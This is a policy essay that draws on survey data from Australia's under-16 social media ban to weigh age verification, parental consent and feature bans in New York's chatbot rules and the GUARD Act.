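Platforms deactivated, removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first days of Australia's under-16 social media ban, according to the Prime Minister's *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that they had done the same to more than 300,000 others by March. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts.

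The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, published its first evaluation, *Early days, early insights*, in 2026. It followed 803 children in that age group from just before the ban to three months after it. The table shows what the children and their parents reported.

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
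| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parent unaware of the child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the ban still had one. If the sample is representative, the number of account holders fell by only about 200,000, despite the millions of accounts removed. The usage figure overstates evasion because it includes children who legally watched YouTube without logging in.

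A smaller study of 408 adolescents, published in the British Medical Journal, had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that over 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% reported using someone else's. Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16. The ban may therefore have prevented a rise among the younger group, though the two groups may simply have different habits.

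#### Why the age checks failed

Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) told the eSafety Commissioner that one reason was that at least one platform had not yet asked them to prove their age. Other reasons included an account that listed their age as 16 or above (37.1%) and a check that got their age wrong (18.2%). Fewer said a parent had helped them get around the ban (10.9%) or that they had used a VPN, which hides a user's location (7.4%). Children could give more than one reason.

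Most of these children needed no clever workaround, because the platforms had barely tried to stop them. The share of accounts that survived was therefore high mainly because enforcement was weak, and it may since have fallen. Meta had removed about 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June (Meta, 2026). The total had reached 1,536,000 by early December (The Straits Times, *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*, 2026), although regulators said that many teenagers still used the services.

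New York's chatbot rule should avoid the most common failure in Australia, because a company that never asks for a user's age is not allowed to give that user the forbidden features. A child who fools a face scan or borrows an adult's identification would still get them.

#### Where the children went

Children reported more messaging and gaming after the ban, but no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots. This is only weak evidence that lonely teenagers won't replace social media with AI companions, because most kept their access to social media and few needed a replacement. The study also had no comparison group and measured habits at different times of the school year.

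Wellbeing, self-esteem, sleep quality and psychological distress did not change measurably. Most children (65.4%) said the ban had not affected them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. This is a poor test of whether less social media helps children, because it covered only three months and most account holders escaped the ban. Even a strict ban might improve average mental health only slightly, since reviews cited in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

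The increase in parents who did not know what their children were doing is more worrying. Children may be hiding a forbidden habit, or parents may assume the law has ended it. Media attention before the ban may also have made parents unusually alert when they first answered the survey. If a ban on companion chatbots had the same effect, a child who still used one and ran into trouble might be less likely to tell anyone.

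The ban also eased the pressure on parents to follow other parents' choices, which separate consent from each parent cannot easily do. A parent who refuses alone may leave a child out of a group of friends, so each parent's decision depends on what the others allow. After three months, the share of parents who felt this pressure had fallen from 22.6% to 17.3%, and the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out had fallen from 43.3% to 36.3%. This advantage is probably smaller for chatbots, because a child can talk to one alone, and a child without one misses little when classmates use them.

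### The case against bans and age checks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank partly funded by technology companies. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its analyst Ambrose (2026) argues that lawmakers are repeating the mistakes they made with social media by relying on bans, age verification and vague definitions of harm. She accepts that suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, but prefers parental controls and rules aimed at documented harms. Families differ, and a parent knows better than a legislature whether a particular child can handle a chatbot.

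The argument for parental consent is strongest for features that help some children and harm others. It is weaker when a chatbot encourages self-harm or sexual talk, because hardly any parent would approve of either. It also relies on parents using controls that most have so far ignored.

EFF, the digital rights group, objects to the GUARD Act because it would make adults prove their age too. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and an identity check could connect those conversations to their names. Identity records can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identification photographs of about 70,000 users from an outside company that stored them for age checks.

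Suppose one in ten users of a chatbot is a minor. For every 1,000 users, the company has to check 900 adults, and a check that catches 80% of minors protects 80 children. The check is worthwhile if the average harm prevented per protected child is more than 11.25 times the average burden on an adult. It would easily meet that threshold if adults only had to spend ten seconds on a face scan, but much less easily if many adults feared exposure and stopped asking for help.

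New York's law reduces the burden of age checks in two ways. Its rules on deletion and anonymity would limit the damage from a leak if companies followed them. An adult who refuses the check can also keep using the chatbot without the forbidden features. The chatbot would no longer remember personal matters from earlier conversations, for example. The GUARD Act would require a check just to have an account.

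Face scans cannot replace documents for everyone. In 2024 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software's age estimates were wrong by about three years on average. Software that accurate can tell a 10-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. If companies make the scan stricter to catch older teenagers, more young adults will have to prove their age another way.

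#### Letting parents mark the device

Ambrose's alternative is a "child flag". Parents would mark a phone as a child's when they set it up, and apps would have to check for the mark and block age-restricted content on marked phones. Adults would not have to prove their age. Meta similarly wants phones or app stores to verify age once and obtain parental consent, and in November it began using an age signal from Apple in Australia. This arrangement would benefit Meta by moving much of the work to Apple and Google.

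If the flag is optional, a child whose parents do nothing is treated as an adult, whereas New York treats a user whose age hasn't been checked like a child. The flag would therefore best protect children with attentive parents. Children with the least supervision, who may be most at risk from a companion chatbot, would get no protection unless someone else set the flag, such as the shop that sold the phone. Age verification by the app store would reach more of these children, but adults would again lose some privacy.

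### Which decisions to leave to parents

Lawmakers can ban some chatbot features and require parental consent for others. A ban suits chatbots that encourage suicide or secrecy, have sexual conversations with children, or claim to be human. Letting parents approve this behavior would preserve almost no good uses, and parents could not supervise thousands of private messages closely enough to catch it. Australia's experience is a reason to enforce the age check, but it doesn't justify letting parents waive such a ban, because a consent requirement would need the same check.

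Memory, role-play and expressed opinions are better suited to parental consent. They can deepen a child's attachment to a chatbot, but they also help with languages, schoolwork and disabilities. New York could require these features to be off by default and let parents turn on each one separately after receiving an explanation written by the state. Parents would have to renew their consent each year. Companies should not be allowed to make the rest of the service worse for children whose parents refuse.

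Parental consent would help only if parents could tell harmful uses from benign ones fairly well, and nobody has tested whether they can. New York could run a trial that lets some families, but not others, approve chatbot memory for schoolwork, then compare the children's learning, distress and time spent with the chatbot. If parents approved memory as often for children who already struggled to stop using the chatbot as for other children, their consent would screen out very little harmful use, and the ban should stay.
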